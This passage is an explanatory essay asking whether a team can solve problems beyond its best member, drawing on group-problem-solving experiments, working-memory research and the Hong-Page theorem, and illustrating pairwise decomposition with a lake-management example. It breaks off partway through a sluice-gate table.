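# Can a team be more capable than its most intelligent member? Division of labour in analysing interacting systems

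## What it means for a team to outdo its best member

Psychologists have spent about a century comparing how groups and individuals perform on puzzles, estimates, quizzes and decisions. One question is whether a group can solve a problem that none of its members can solve alone.

The managers of a lake might want to know what will happen to the trout if nearby farms halve their use of fertiliser. Fertiliser feeds algae, which cloud the water and shade the weeds where young fish hide. When the algae die and rot, they use up oxygen. Tiny animals graze on the algae, small fish eat the tiny animals, and trout eat the small fish. Once the managers include water temperature, birds, anglers and so on, they soon have twenty parts and 190 pairs of parts that might affect each other, which is more than anyone can picture at once.

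People disagree about what a team could do here. Some think a group cannot solve a problem harder than its best member could solve alone, since every idea has to fit inside somebody's head (the best-member limit). Others think a team can study the lake pair by pair, with each pair small enough for one person to think about, and then combine the findings into an answer that no member could have reached alone (pairwise decomposition).

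### Three meanings of "more capable"

A group can be more capable than its members in at least three ways, so the two sides can easily misunderstand each other. The group can finish work faster, as when ten people peel a sack of potatoes that one person could eventually peel alone. It can draw on more knowledge, as when one member reads Portuguese and another knows tax law. The dispute is about the third way, which is solving a harder problem, meaning one that no member could solve alone however long they tried.

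A rough test is to give the best member unlimited time and every fact the colleagues know. If the best member then succeeds, the group's advantage was extra hours or knowledge. If the best member still fails and the group succeeds, a team can be more capable than its best member.

Many of the examples people offer don't pass this test. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, gives a typical list of three cases in which people cooperate on a cognitive task "that no one member could perform". Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, so they do more work. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than anyone on its staff, and a trivia team can answer more questions than any of its members, because each group has more knowledge than any one person in it. The hospital is a strong case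 of its kind, because no doctor lives long enough to learn every specialty. But for each treatment there may well be someone on the staff who can carry it out alone, so the example doesn't show what happens when nobody can solve a particular problem alone.

One of the mechanisms that AI Impacts lists comes closer. People in a group spot one another's wrong suggestions, whereas someone working alone can miss their own mistake for a week, so a group might solve a problem on which each member would have got stuck. This breaks the best-member limit if "could solve" means "would solve, on an ordinary attempt", but not if it means "is able to follow the whole solution", since the best member may well understand the corrected answer. Defenders of the limit usually need the second, stronger reading, and the lake is a better test of it than a puzzle designed to mislead.

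### What to compare a group with

"Better than its members" also needs a standard of comparison. Researchers on small groups use the word synergy for a gain in performance that comes from members interacting. They call it weak synergy when the group does better than its average member would alone, and strong synergy when it does better than its best member would alone. A group can achieve weak synergy just by noticing who is good at the task and copying that person. Only strong synergy is relevant to whether a team can outdo its best member, though even strong synergy can be misleading.

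Suppose three people take a twelve-question quiz separately, and then take it again together.

| | Questions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| Ben | 1 to 4, 8, 9 | 6 |
| Cara | 1 to 3, 8, 10 | 5 |
| The three together | 1 to 8 | 8 |

The average member scores 6 and the best member, Ann, scores 7. The group scores 8, so it shows strong synergy on the quiz as a whole. But at least one member had answered each of those eight questions correctly alone. Ann missed question 8, for example, and Ben and Cara supplied the answer. If the group had used the right answer whenever any member had one, a rule psychologists call "truth wins", it would have scored 10.

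Ann is the best member on the quiz overall, but Ben is the best on question 9. To find out whether the group can solve harder problems than its members can, we have to look at questions 11 and 12, which all three missed. A correct group answer to either would be relevant evidence, but it might be a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question, and members who missed a question in a timed test may still be able to solve it.

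In 1964 Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow described an "assembly bonus effect", in which a group exceeds either its most capable member or the combined contributions of its individual members. These are very different standards. In the quiz, a score of 8 meets the first but not the second. A researcher's choice of standard can determine the result, and student groups that easily outscore their best member on a whole test have looked much less impressive when judged question by question.

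There is a further complication, which is that a group has more people in it. If each person has a probability $p$ of solving a puzzle, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ people solves it is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 4$ this comes to 0.76, so at least one of four people working separately will solve the puzzle about three times in four, compared with three times in ten for one person. Experimenters therefore compare a real group with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working separately. They either pool the nominal group's results or take the best one. A real group that solves the puzzle 76% of the time has gained nothing from talking. This comparison matters when interpreting early work such as a 1932 experiment by Marjorie Shaw, cited by AI Impacts, in which four-person groups solved problems much more often than individuals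 did.

The dispute begins with the case where $p$ is zero for everyone. The formula then gives the nominal group a chance of zero too, whatever its size. Adding people who cannot solve the problem individually helps only if they do something together that none of them does alone.

### Why the kind of task matters

In *Group Processes and Productivity* (1972), the social psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how members' efforts produce the group's result. Four of his types matter here.

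In an additive task, such as clearing snow from a car park, the group's output is the sum of what its members do. The group outdoes its best shoveller as soon as anyone else clears some snow, but only by getting more work done.

In a disjunctive task, such as a riddle, the group needs one right answer and adopts one member's. If members only propose answers they have already reached alone, the group can do no better than whoever is best at that riddle, so the best-member limit is almost true by definition. The group may do worse if the others talk that person out of their answer.

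In a conjunctive task, every member has to succeed. Climbers on one rope, for example, move at the pace of the slowest, so the team cannot be faster than its best climber.

A divisible task is one that people can split into different subtasks, as a plumber, an electrician and a roofer do when they build a house. Steiner contrasted it with a unitary task, which people cannot usefully split. A divisible task can also be of another type, because the group still has to combine the pieces. If every piece must be right, for example, the task is also conjunctive. If the group gives the easy pieces of such a task to its weak members and the hard pieces to its strong ones, it can do better than its weakest member would.

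Analysing the lake looks like a task of this mixed sort, and its conjunctive part is a concern. If a team studies all 190 pairs and gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, its chance of getting every pair right is $0.99^{190}$, or about 15%. Requiring every pair to be right is probably too strict, since a mistake about birds and weeds may hardly affect the forecast for trout. Still, dividing the work can create a new way to fail even when each piece is easy.

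Much of the disagreement is about whether analysing the lake is more like solving the riddle or building the house. People who defend the best-member limit tend to have in mind problems that somebody must see whole, while those who reject it tend to think of problems that can be divided into parts. Evidence from one type of task doesn't automatically transfer to the other, so neither an experiment on riddles nor a well-built house necessarily shows whether a team can analyse the lake better than its best member could.

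### How much one person can hold in mind

Nobody can picture the whole lake, because working memory, the store in which a person holds and manipulates several items at once, is small. Psychologists have tried for decades to measure its size.

The best-known figure for the limit of working memory is seven, from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller compared the sevens found in memory experiments with the seven seas and the seven deadly sins, and suspected "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". He was more interested in how people get round the limit by grouping items into chunks. A chunk is a set of items learned so well that it takes up one place in working memory. Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, illustrates this with the letters "fbicbsibmirs". Most people can't hold twelve separate letters, but someone who notices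 FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember.

Chunking makes the limit hard to measure, because one place in memory may hold several letters. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) therefore looked at experiments that prevent people from building larger chunks. In some, people see a large array of items too briefly to rehearse them. In others, they repeat one word over and over while the items appear. Under these conditions people hold about four chunks on average, with population averages between three and five.

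The number is still disputed. Cowan lists seven rival views, among them that memory is limited by time rather than by the number of places, and that different kinds of material have separate limits. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, a later experimental paper, describes another objection, from Juan Pascual-Leone. He argued that Cowan had counted only pieces of factual knowledge, and that adding the mental procedures people keep active would bring the total closer to seven. Cowan replied that the tasks behind the higher figure gave people time to rehearse and form chunks. The dispute hardly matters for the lake, since its twenty parts exceed either number. Chunking matters more, because an ecologist who has watched many lakes may hold algae, murky water and lost oxygen in mind as a single familiar event, so what a beginner sees as twenty parts could be ten for her.

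Even if the managers could remember all twenty parts, they would still need to work out how the parts act on one another. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that the limit on how many items a person can keep active in memory is related to the limit on how many relationships between items they can reason about.

Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain had already tested the limit on how many variables people can relate at once, in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading the kind of data used. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic next to an incomplete description, which participants had to complete to match the graph.

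The graphs displayed statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. One of the topics was cake. Suppose people rate fresh carrot cake 3 points above frozen carrot cake, but fresh chocolate cake only 1 point above frozen. The preference for freshness then differs between flavours by $3-1=2$ points, which is a two-way interaction. If those figures are for iced cakes, and the preference for plain cakes is 2 points in both flavours, then the difference between flavours for plain cakes is $2-2=0$. Icing therefore changes the effect of flavour on the preference for freshness by $2-0=2$ points, which is a three-way interaction. A four-way interaction adds another variable, such as whether the cake is rich or low-fat, and compares two three-way results. Each step takes a difference between differences and doubles the number of bars, from 4 for a two-way interaction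 to 32 for a five-way one.

More bars and more words would make a problem harder even if the relationships were no more complex, so the experimenters matched the amount of material. They compared one three-way problem with eight bars to two separate two-way problems with four bars each, and one four-way problem to two three-way problems.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. In *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland news release about the work, Halford recalls someone at the four-way level saying, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and his co-authors concluded that a structure defined on four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

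Thirty people is a small sample, but a later study found a similar decline with different participants. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave a version of the cake task to 86 college students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. Each student answered two problems of every type. The number who got both right was 75 for the paired two-way problems and 65 for the three-way problems that matched them. It was 63 for the paired three-way problems and 50 for the matching four-way problems, which also took about a quarter longer to solve. (The students also did one of two warm-up exercises, which made no detectable difference to the number of correct answers.)

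Fifty of the 86 students got both problems right, compared with about five expected from guessing among four options per problem. Many people can therefore handle four variables, though they find it hard, which fits a gradual decline better than a sudden limit. Du and Sun did not test five-way problems, and the finding that people drop to chance on them rests on the 2005 experiment.

Halford's team chose interactions because every variable in them has to be considered together, which leaves little room for splitting the problem up. Their result therefore doesn't mean that nobody can understand a system with more than four parts. In other tasks, Du and Sun explain, people can lighten the load by combining several variables into one chunk, or by breaking the problem into subtasks and doing these one after another. People might be able to do a good deal of both when studying a lake in which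 each part affects its neighbours in a simple way, but they might not if the effect of fertiliser on trout depends jointly on temperature, weeds and oxygen.

People also find it hard to notice when they are overloaded. Halford, quoted by the University of Queensland on work such as coordinating fire-fighting, warns that a person with too many variables to consider may slip into a simplified version of the task and make a wrong decision. A lake manager could likewise leave out the weeds and the oxygen and still feel sure of a conclusion about the trout.

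## The case that a group is limited by its best member

Someone who accepts that working memory is small may well conclude that a team can't do much about it. Ten people in a meeting have ten small working memories, and nobody can use a colleague's spare capacity. If an idea is too big for each of them, it seems too big for all of them together.

The view that a group is limited by its best member is compatible with groups getting more done, or knowing more, than any one person. It is easiest to defend for problems that people can't usefully split, where somebody has to have the idea. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, comes close to stating it in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video about whether companies resemble highly capable AI systems. He points out that a company that had to win at the strategy game StarCraft would hire the best players and then play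 about as well as they do. Several fairly good players who shared control of one army would still lose to a single very good one. He also mentions the 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat the rest of the world, who cooperated over the internet.

His win is weaker evidence than it looks, because he wasn't a member of the team he beat. To test the limit, we would need to know whether the crowd played better than its own strongest player, and we can't learn that from the result. The StarCraft example is a prediction, though a plausible one. Robert Sternberg and Wendy Williams found that the highest IQ in a group predicted the quality of its work well, but the case for the limit rests mainly on argument.

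### Adding people to a problem that none of them can solve

A nominal group of $n$ people, each with an independent chance $p$ of solving a puzzle, succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p = 0.2$, that probability is 0.67 for five members and 0.99 for twenty. If $p = 0$, it is zero for a group of any size.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, proposed the same formula as an account of real groups. A eureka problem has a solution that everyone can easily recognise once someone finds it. In their Model A, a group solves such a problem if at least one member can, and talking adds nothing.

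They tested the model on Shaw's 1932 experiment, which social scientists often cited as evidence that people solve problems better together. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her own husband is there. In another, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. The last puzzle is to move a stack of three discs one at a time without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

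| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Model A prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

The groups did only slightly better on the husbands and discs puzzles than four people working separately would have, and Lorge and Solomon found that chance could easily explain the difference. Talking may therefore have contributed nothing to the groups' large advantage over individuals on these two puzzles. Other researchers, including Ronald Hoppe in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, used the model as a baseline for judging groups.

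The results for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle fit poorly with the idea that a group is limited by its best member. No individual solved the puzzle, but three of the five groups did. Lorge and Solomon calculated that, under Model A, such a gap would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so they rejected the model for this puzzle.

Still, $p$ could be above zero even though all 21 individuals failed. If one student in eight could solve the puzzle, all 21 would fail about 6% of the time. Groups of four would succeed about 41% of the time, so three successes out of five would be unremarkable. The groups had also worked on the puzzles in sequence, and Lorge and Solomon suspected that groups learn more from one such puzzle to the next than individuals do. No one in the successful groups tried the puzzle alone, so we can't know whether their best members would have solved it. With only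 five groups, I would treat the result as a hint that groups can do better than their best members.

Many problems have better and worse answers rather than one right one, and on these a larger group helps, though each added member helps less. In Miles's toy model, the quality of each person's ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. A team asks everyone for an idea and keeps the best, so its final idea always comes from one individual, however large the team. The best idea averages about 131 with ten people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 for a hundred people and 135 for a thousand, which are closer to what a standard deviation of 10 would produce.)

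That last point is true of the toy model by construction, because the team can only choose from what individuals suggest. The same is true of the formula, in which nobody builds on what anyone else has said. If $p$ is zero for everyone, the arithmetic is conclusive only if people can't assemble a solution from pieces, so a defender of the limit needs a reason to think they can't.

### Ideas that have to fit in one head

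Raymond Arnold (Raemon on the forum LessWrong) suggests a possible reason in *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, a short post he marked as a draft. He argues that people create new concepts by combining ones they already have, and that they can only combine what they can hold in mind together, usually four to seven chunks. A whiteboard helps somewhat, perhaps raising the limit to ten, though he admits he made up the ten. If an idea has thirty parts that somebody must consider at once, even the cleverest person in the field can't invent it in that form.

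Arnold writes about how research fields make progress, but his argument extends naturally to teams. If six people each hold five pages of a thirty-page contract in memory, and its meaning depends on combining one clause from every page, none of them knows what the contract means. It's not obvious how talking would help, because each clause a colleague explains takes up space in the listener's memory, and talking doesn't increase how much anyone can hold.

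Arnold thinks ideas with thirty parts may eventually come within reach. When he first learns a concept made of five smaller ones, it takes up five places, but once he comes to think of it as one thing, it takes up only one. He therefore wants research fields to invest in distillation, which means improving explanations until people can treat a cluster of ideas as a single concept. He suggests that Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, was such a good idea partly because a specialist who didn't understand something could walk down the hall and question the person who had invented it.

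Distillation can shrink a problem quickly. A person with room for six chunks could learn thirty parts as five bundles of six, practising each bundle until it counts as one chunk, then think about the five together. Someone with room for only four would need a second round of bundling, since one round covers up to $4 \times 4 = 16$ parts and two cover up to $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$.

It isn't clear that this refutes the limit. Colleagues who distil ideas increase what the best member can hold, but the best member is still the one who has the final idea, so a defender can say that the limit has moved up along with that person. I think this is a fair reply, but an expensive one. If "what the best member could do" includes everything that person could do after years of excellent explanations, a group can get enormously further than any of its members would have got in isolation. The limit then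 excludes only results that no member ever understands as a whole. (A defender might add that the best member could have done all the distilling alone, given long enough.)

Distillation also has limits. A commenter on Arnold's post points out that people have to play with a new concept for a while before it is much use to them. Anyone can follow the definition of a prime number in a minute, but to see that multiplying two huge primes might give you a kind of digital signature, you need to know much more about how primes behave. Bundling can also hide something important. "Bad weather" is a good chunk for someone planning a picnic, but not for a farmer whose crop needs the rain and will die in the frost.

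Arnold offers no experiment, and the most important premise, that someone must consider all the parts of a new idea at once, is also the one that most needs evidence. Much intellectual work doesn't seem to require this. A mathematician may prove a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), forget the details of the proof, and go on using the lemma for years, as long as she remembers what it states and that it is true. The memory argument is strong for ideas that are hard to handle this way, such as the four-variable interactions that Halford and his colleagues devised so that people would have to consider every variable together. It is an open question how many important problems are like that.

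### Knowing a good answer when you see it

Even if one member proposes an answer far beyond what the others could have found, the others may not recognise its merit. Whoever makes the decisions then limits the group, which may do worse than its best member.

Miles gives an example from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake. The move, number 37, more or less won the game. Miles argues that a committee of strong human players would almost certainly have rejected it, even if one of them had happened to suggest it.

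The obvious objection is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can check that $83 \times 97$ works. Miles accepts this for many problems but points out that it fails for others, such as designing a rocket. Anyone can see that a design was flawed after the rocket explodes, but telling from the blueprints that it will explode takes much the same skill as designing one that won't. Recognising a good answer is therefore most likely to be a problem when a trial is slow, expensive or impossible to repeat. Our lake managers have only one lake, and by the time they can see whether a forecast about the trout was right, they have already acted on it.

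It is easy to add this to the formula. Let $r$ be the probability that the group accepts a correct answer once a member has proposed it. The group's chance then becomes

$$r\,[1-(1-p)^n].$$

If each of five members has a probability $p = 0.2$ of solving the problem alone, and the group adopts a correct solution with probability $r = 0.5$ once a member finds one, the group's chance of success is 0.34, compared with 0.67 when $r = 1$. Lorge and Solomon in effect set $r$ to 1, because they didn't expect an incapable majority to overrule a capable minority in Shaw's groups. That seems reasonable for river puzzles, where anyone can check each crossing for a broken rule.

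The psychology paper *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared groups with individuals on a task where the answer is less obvious and people must form hypotheses from evidence. When there was more potential information, group members disagreed more. They responded by voting less, taking turns more, and proposing more hypotheses that had emerged only in the group. Very few of these hypotheses were correct. In a second experiment, with more time, the groups did as well as the best individuals.

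These results support part of the case. Groups that match the best individuals must be fairly good at recognising a correct answer when a member has one. But to beat its best member, a group would need correct ideas to come out of the discussion, and nearly all the ideas that did so here were wrong, though a few were right. Forming a hypothesis is also harder to divide among people than building a house, so I wouldn't apply the finding to work that people can divide.

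Shaw's experiment hints that people can judge ideas they couldn't have had. According to AI Impacts, nobody solved the last two of her problems, yet most of the suggestions that groups rejected on them were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who proposed it. So people who can't solve a problem may still be able to catch one another's errors. But if nearly all the suggestions were wrong, most of those rejected at random would have been wrong too. A group also needs to keep the good idea, as well as reject the bad ones.

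### More minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes between having more thinkers and having better ones. He describes three ways a system could far surpass human beings. A speed superintelligence would do what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of many lesser minds whose combined performance is far beyond anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence would think better than people do, much as people think better than other animals.

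*Are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, applies these categories to companies. Companies come closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone, a task far beyond any one person, because people can break the work into pieces small enough for one person and do them in parallel. Companies don't have the quality kind. Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to do so.

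I suspect most people share this intuition about the physicists, but it doesn't establish the best-member limit, because Einstein, like Kasparov, isn't on the team. The limit implies that ten thousand average physicists could solve nothing harder than the best of them could solve alone. They might do far better than that and still fall far short of Einstein. Einstein also had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, who introduced him to the geometry the theory needed. Arnold wants more conversations of this sort.

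Bostrom's categories help to state the disagreement, but they can't resolve it. People who accept the limit think that adding minds increases a group's breadth but never its quality. Their opponents think that breadth, properly organised, can sometimes substitute for quality.

Andy Williams argues for a similar-sounding but rather different limit in his preprint *Limits to the Problem-Solving Ability of Human Groups*. He claims that some complex problems are beyond human groups as people now organise them, because of limits in both human thinking and human organisation. He believes such groups lack, among other things, a common measure of how well a solution works and a way to break collective behaviour into reusable parts. He proposes a "General Collective Intelligence" platform, a system for organising cooperation that would let groups solve problems they can't solve now.

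Williams agrees that ordinary groups face a ceiling but doesn't think the best member sets it. If better organisation could raise the ceiling without changing the members, the best-member limit would be false. His evidence so far consists of demonstrations with generative AI that illustrate the limits he has in mind. He leaves testing his hypotheses to future work, including a large competition between universities, and for now his paper gives neither side much evidence.

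### When the problem comes in stages

The arguments for the limit are strongest when a problem has no separate parts. Lorge and Solomon doubted that even Shaw's puzzles were like this. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, but none of the groups did. Lorge and Solomon suggested that the puzzle has two stages. The solver first has to see that the boat should carry just one couple, though it holds three people, and then has to work through the remaining crossings, which they compared to "repetitious knitting". The person who sees the first step may not be the one who is good at working through the rest.

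Suppose a problem has $s$ independent stages, and a member gets stage $j$ right with probability $p_j$. Someone working alone has to get every stage right. A group needs at least one member to get each stage right, and it can be a different member each time:

$$P_{\text{alone}} = \prod_{j=1}^{s} p_j, \qquad P_{\text{group}} = \prod_{j=1}^{s}\left[1-(1-p_j)^n\right].$$

With three stages and $p_j = 0.3$ for each, one person succeeds with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. A group of five gets each stage right with probability $1-0.7^5 = 0.83$, and all three with probability 0.58. If the five worked separately, the chance that at least one of them finished would be only 0.13. Individual ability is the same in both cases, so the rise from 0.13 to 0.58 comes entirely from members continuing from stages that others have completed.

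A defender can reply that someone with a 0.027 chance of success, or about one in 37, will eventually solve the problem given enough fresh attempts, so it wasn't beyond the best member in the strong sense. Lorge and Solomon's Model B avoids this objection by allowing for people who can't do one of the stages of a two-stage problem at all. It sorts people into those who can do both stages, only the first, only the second, or neither. A group with one person who can do only the first stage and three who can do only the second will solve the problem, even though none of the four could solve it alone.

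For the husbands puzzle, Lorge and Solomon supposed that 15% of people could do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. On those figures, 61% of four-person groups succeed, and about 13% of all groups succeed without a member who could solve the whole puzzle alone. Shaw's groups succeeded 60% of the time, but the match isn't evidence for the model, because Lorge and Solomon chose the percentages to give a result close to Shaw's. They proposed measuring the percentages by giving people who fail the first stage its solution and counting how many can then finish.

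Their proposed experiment also shows what the two sides disagree about. Once somebody tells me how the first stage goes, I can solve the rest. A defender of the limit may say that I was only missing a fact, and that the best member could have solved the problem with all the relevant facts. But that "fact" is half of the solution, and I couldn't have worked it out. If partial solutions count as facts, the limit can never fail on a problem with stages, since whoever does the last stage could always have "solved" the problem given everyone else's results. For the limit to be a claim that could be false, I think we have to count partial solutions as part of the work.

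The group must still recognise a correct step at each stage. If it accepts a correct step with probability 0.8 at each of the three stages, its chance of success drops from 0.58 to 0.29. The probability of acceptance would have to fall to about 0.36 per stage before the group did no better than one person alone. The group can therefore reject many correct steps and still do better than one person, but only if somebody knows where one stage ends and the next begins. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, doubts that people can usually find such divisions.

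### Taking over where others are stuck

In 2004, the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published the best-known mathematical argument that a group can do better than its most able members. Their theorem is roughly that, under certain conditions, a large enough random selection of problem-solvers will beat a group of the individually best ones. Romaniega (2023) severely criticises the theorem in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, but also gives a small example that makes the mechanism easy to follow.

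A problem has four possible answers, *a* to *d*, and *d* is the best. Each solver either improves the answer it is given or leaves it alone.

| Answer handed over | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

If each starting answer is equally likely, solver 1 averages 0.75 and the other two about 0.69 each, so solver 1 is the best member. Starting from *a*, however, solver 1 gets stuck at *b*, and solver 2 can't leave *a*. If they work together, solver 1 moves from *a* to *b*, solver 2 from *b* to *c*, and solver 1 from *c* to *d*. The pair reaches *d* from every starting point, whereas two copies of solver 1 still average 0.75. Even without solver 1, solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81.

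Romaniega's main objection is that the theorem's assumptions already lead to its conclusion. Hong and Page assume that for every answer except the best one, some solver can improve it, that no solver ever makes an answer worse, and that all solvers agree on which answers are better. With a finite list of answers, a group that includes every kind of solver must then reach the best one, because someone can improve any lesser answer and nobody makes it worse. The rival group consists in effect of copies of the single best solver, who all get stuck on the same answers. William Geller and Michał Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), call this the main deficiency of the model. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had earlier pointed out that the theorem also needs an assumption Hong and Page didn't state, that no two answers are equally good.

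Romaniega argues that the theorem requires someone who can make progress where the others can't, and he thinks it misleading to describe this as a victory of diversity over ability. I find his objection convincing against using the theorem as evidence about real committees or democracies, but less convincing against the small example. Anyone who thinks the best-member limit is a matter of logic has to explain how solvers 1 and 2 get from *a* to *d*, and the example requires no unusual talent, only solvers who get stuck in different places. They must also agree on what counts as an improvement, and people who worry about recognition doubt that real groups can do that.

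Geller and Misiurewicz built a simpler model, in which team members have different skills but never continue each other's unfinished work. Only certain skills from a longer list help with a given problem, and each member has some chance of making progress with each skill. Suppose there are twenty skills, only one of which will help, and two people who each have two skills that work half the time. If both have the same two skills, the pair makes progress on 7.5% of such problems on average. If their skills don't overlap, it makes progress on 10%, because the pair can attempt more kinds of problem. But on any one problem, the pair's chance of failing is one member's chance of failing multiplied by the other's, as in Model A, so the pair has no chance of making progress if neither member has any chance alone.

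## The case that a team can go further by dividing a system into pairs

The case for the team depends on members using one another's unfinished work. Each member finds out something small about the system that isn't a solution on its own, and the team combines these findings into a solution. Members never do this in Geller and Misiurewicz's model.

To analyse the lake in this way, the managers would list its parts and the pairs of parts that affect each other. They would give each pair to somebody who can hold it in mind, and that person would record what the two parts do in each combination. Someone would then combine the records into a forecast. If the combining is simple enough, nobody has to picture the whole lake.

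### Forecasting a combination that nobody has studied

Suppose the managers are considering three measures: halving fertiliser use, planting weeds and limiting angling. One person studies fertiliser and weeds, another fertiliser and angling, and a third weeds and angling, perhaps in a set of similar ponds. Here are some invented results.

| Measures taken | Trout |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Halve fertiliser | 1,200 |
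| Plant weeds | 1,100 |
| Limit angling | 1,150 |
| Halve fertiliser and plant weeds | 1,400 |
| Halve fertiliser and limit angling | 1,350 |
| Plant weeds and limit angling | 1,220 |

Halving fertiliser adds 200 trout and planting weeds adds 100, but doing both adds 400. The pair is therefore worth an extra 100, perhaps because planted weeds grow better in clear water. (This is a two-way interaction, like the one between flavour and freshness in the cake problems.) Fertiliser and angling don't interact, since 200 and 150 make 350. Planting weeds and limiting angling together add 30 fewer trout than the two measures add separately, perhaps because anglers avoid weedy water anyway. If the three measures have no further effect in combination, the forecast for taking all of them is

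$$1000 + (200+100+150) + (100+0-30) = 1520.$$

None of the three people studied all the measures together. Each compared two things, which most of Du and Sun's students could manage.

The team can still go wrong when it combines the results. If the three people report that their pairs add 400, 350 and 220 trout, a manager might add these up and expect 970 more trout, when the right figure is 520. Each measure belongs to two pairs, so the manager has counted each measure's own effect twice. With twenty measures, the same mistake would count each effect nineteen times. Somebody has to know how to remove the repeats, but this requires only arithmetic and no knowledge of trout.

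### Twenty parts

The method saves little work with three measures, because the team has to study seven of the eight possible combinations. The saving grows quickly as the system gets larger. If twenty things affect the trout, and each is either high or low, the lake has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible states. Considering them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about two years.

The lake's parts form only 190 pairs, each with four cases (both high, both low, and one of each in either order), so 760 entries describe the whole lake. At a minute per entry, ten people could fill in the tables in 76 minutes. To forecast the trout for any of the million states, someone looks up one entry in each table and adds the 190 numbers, keeping only a running total in mind. Thirty parts would have more than a billion states, but only 435 pairs and 1,740 entries.

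This works if the effects are pairwise and add up. If $x_i$ is the setting of part $i$, and $f_{ij}$ is the table for parts $i$ and $j$, the number of trout must be

$$f(x) = \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

To avoid the double counting, the team puts each part's own effect into only one of that part's tables. Because the tables overlap, the team doesn't strictly need all 760 entries and could work everything out from 211 numbers: one starting value, twenty separate effects and 190 pair effects.

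Computer scientists use the same formula to coordinate teams of programs. *RMB-DPOP* (2020), for example, describes problems in which each program controls one part and each interacting pair has its own table of costs. However, Gupta, Hare and colleagues prove in *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, that no sum of pair tables can reproduce certain effects of three or more parts. The sum may still be a useful approximation, as *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) points out. If the sum missed a joint effect of five trout from planting weeds, halving fertiliser and limiting angling, the managers would hardly care, but they would care if it missed an effect of 500.

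The 190 findings also don't all have to be exactly right, because their errors can partly cancel when they are added. If each entry is wrong by about ten trout, in a random direction, the total will typically be wrong by about $10\sqrt{190}$, or 138. This depends on the errors being independent. If everyone uses the same faulty net and overestimates by ten, the total will be 1,900 too high.

A team that records which conditions occur together may also find that its records contradict one another. Suppose algae, weeds and tiny animals are each abundant in half of all years. One person reports that either algae or weeds are abundant every year, but never both. A second reports the same of weeds and tiny animals, and a third the same of algae and tiny animals. Any two of these reports could be true, but all three can't be. *Accelerated Message Passing for Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2020)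 describes the general problem that findings about pairs can agree wherever they overlap and still match no possible state of affairs for the whole system. The managers at least learn from the contradiction that someone has made a mistake, which they couldn't have learned from any one report.

### Finding the best state by passing messages

With a complete set of tables, the managers can forecast the trout in any state, but they still have to find the best state. A computer can check a million states quickly, but each extra part doubles the number of states, and a hundred parts have about $10^{30}$. The managers can't simply choose the best entry in every table, because the tables share parts. The best entry for weeds and fertiliser may require many weeds, while the best for weeds and angling may require few.

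If the interactions form a chain, though, a team can find the best state without anyone looking beyond their immediate neighbours. For example, the river that feeds the lake might have four sluice gates, numbered from the top, each open or shut. The value of each stretch depends on whether the gates at its two ends are open.

| Stretch | Both gates open | Upper open, lower shut | Upper shut, lower open | Both gates shut |
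|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 to gate 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gate 2 to gate 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gate 3 to gate 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

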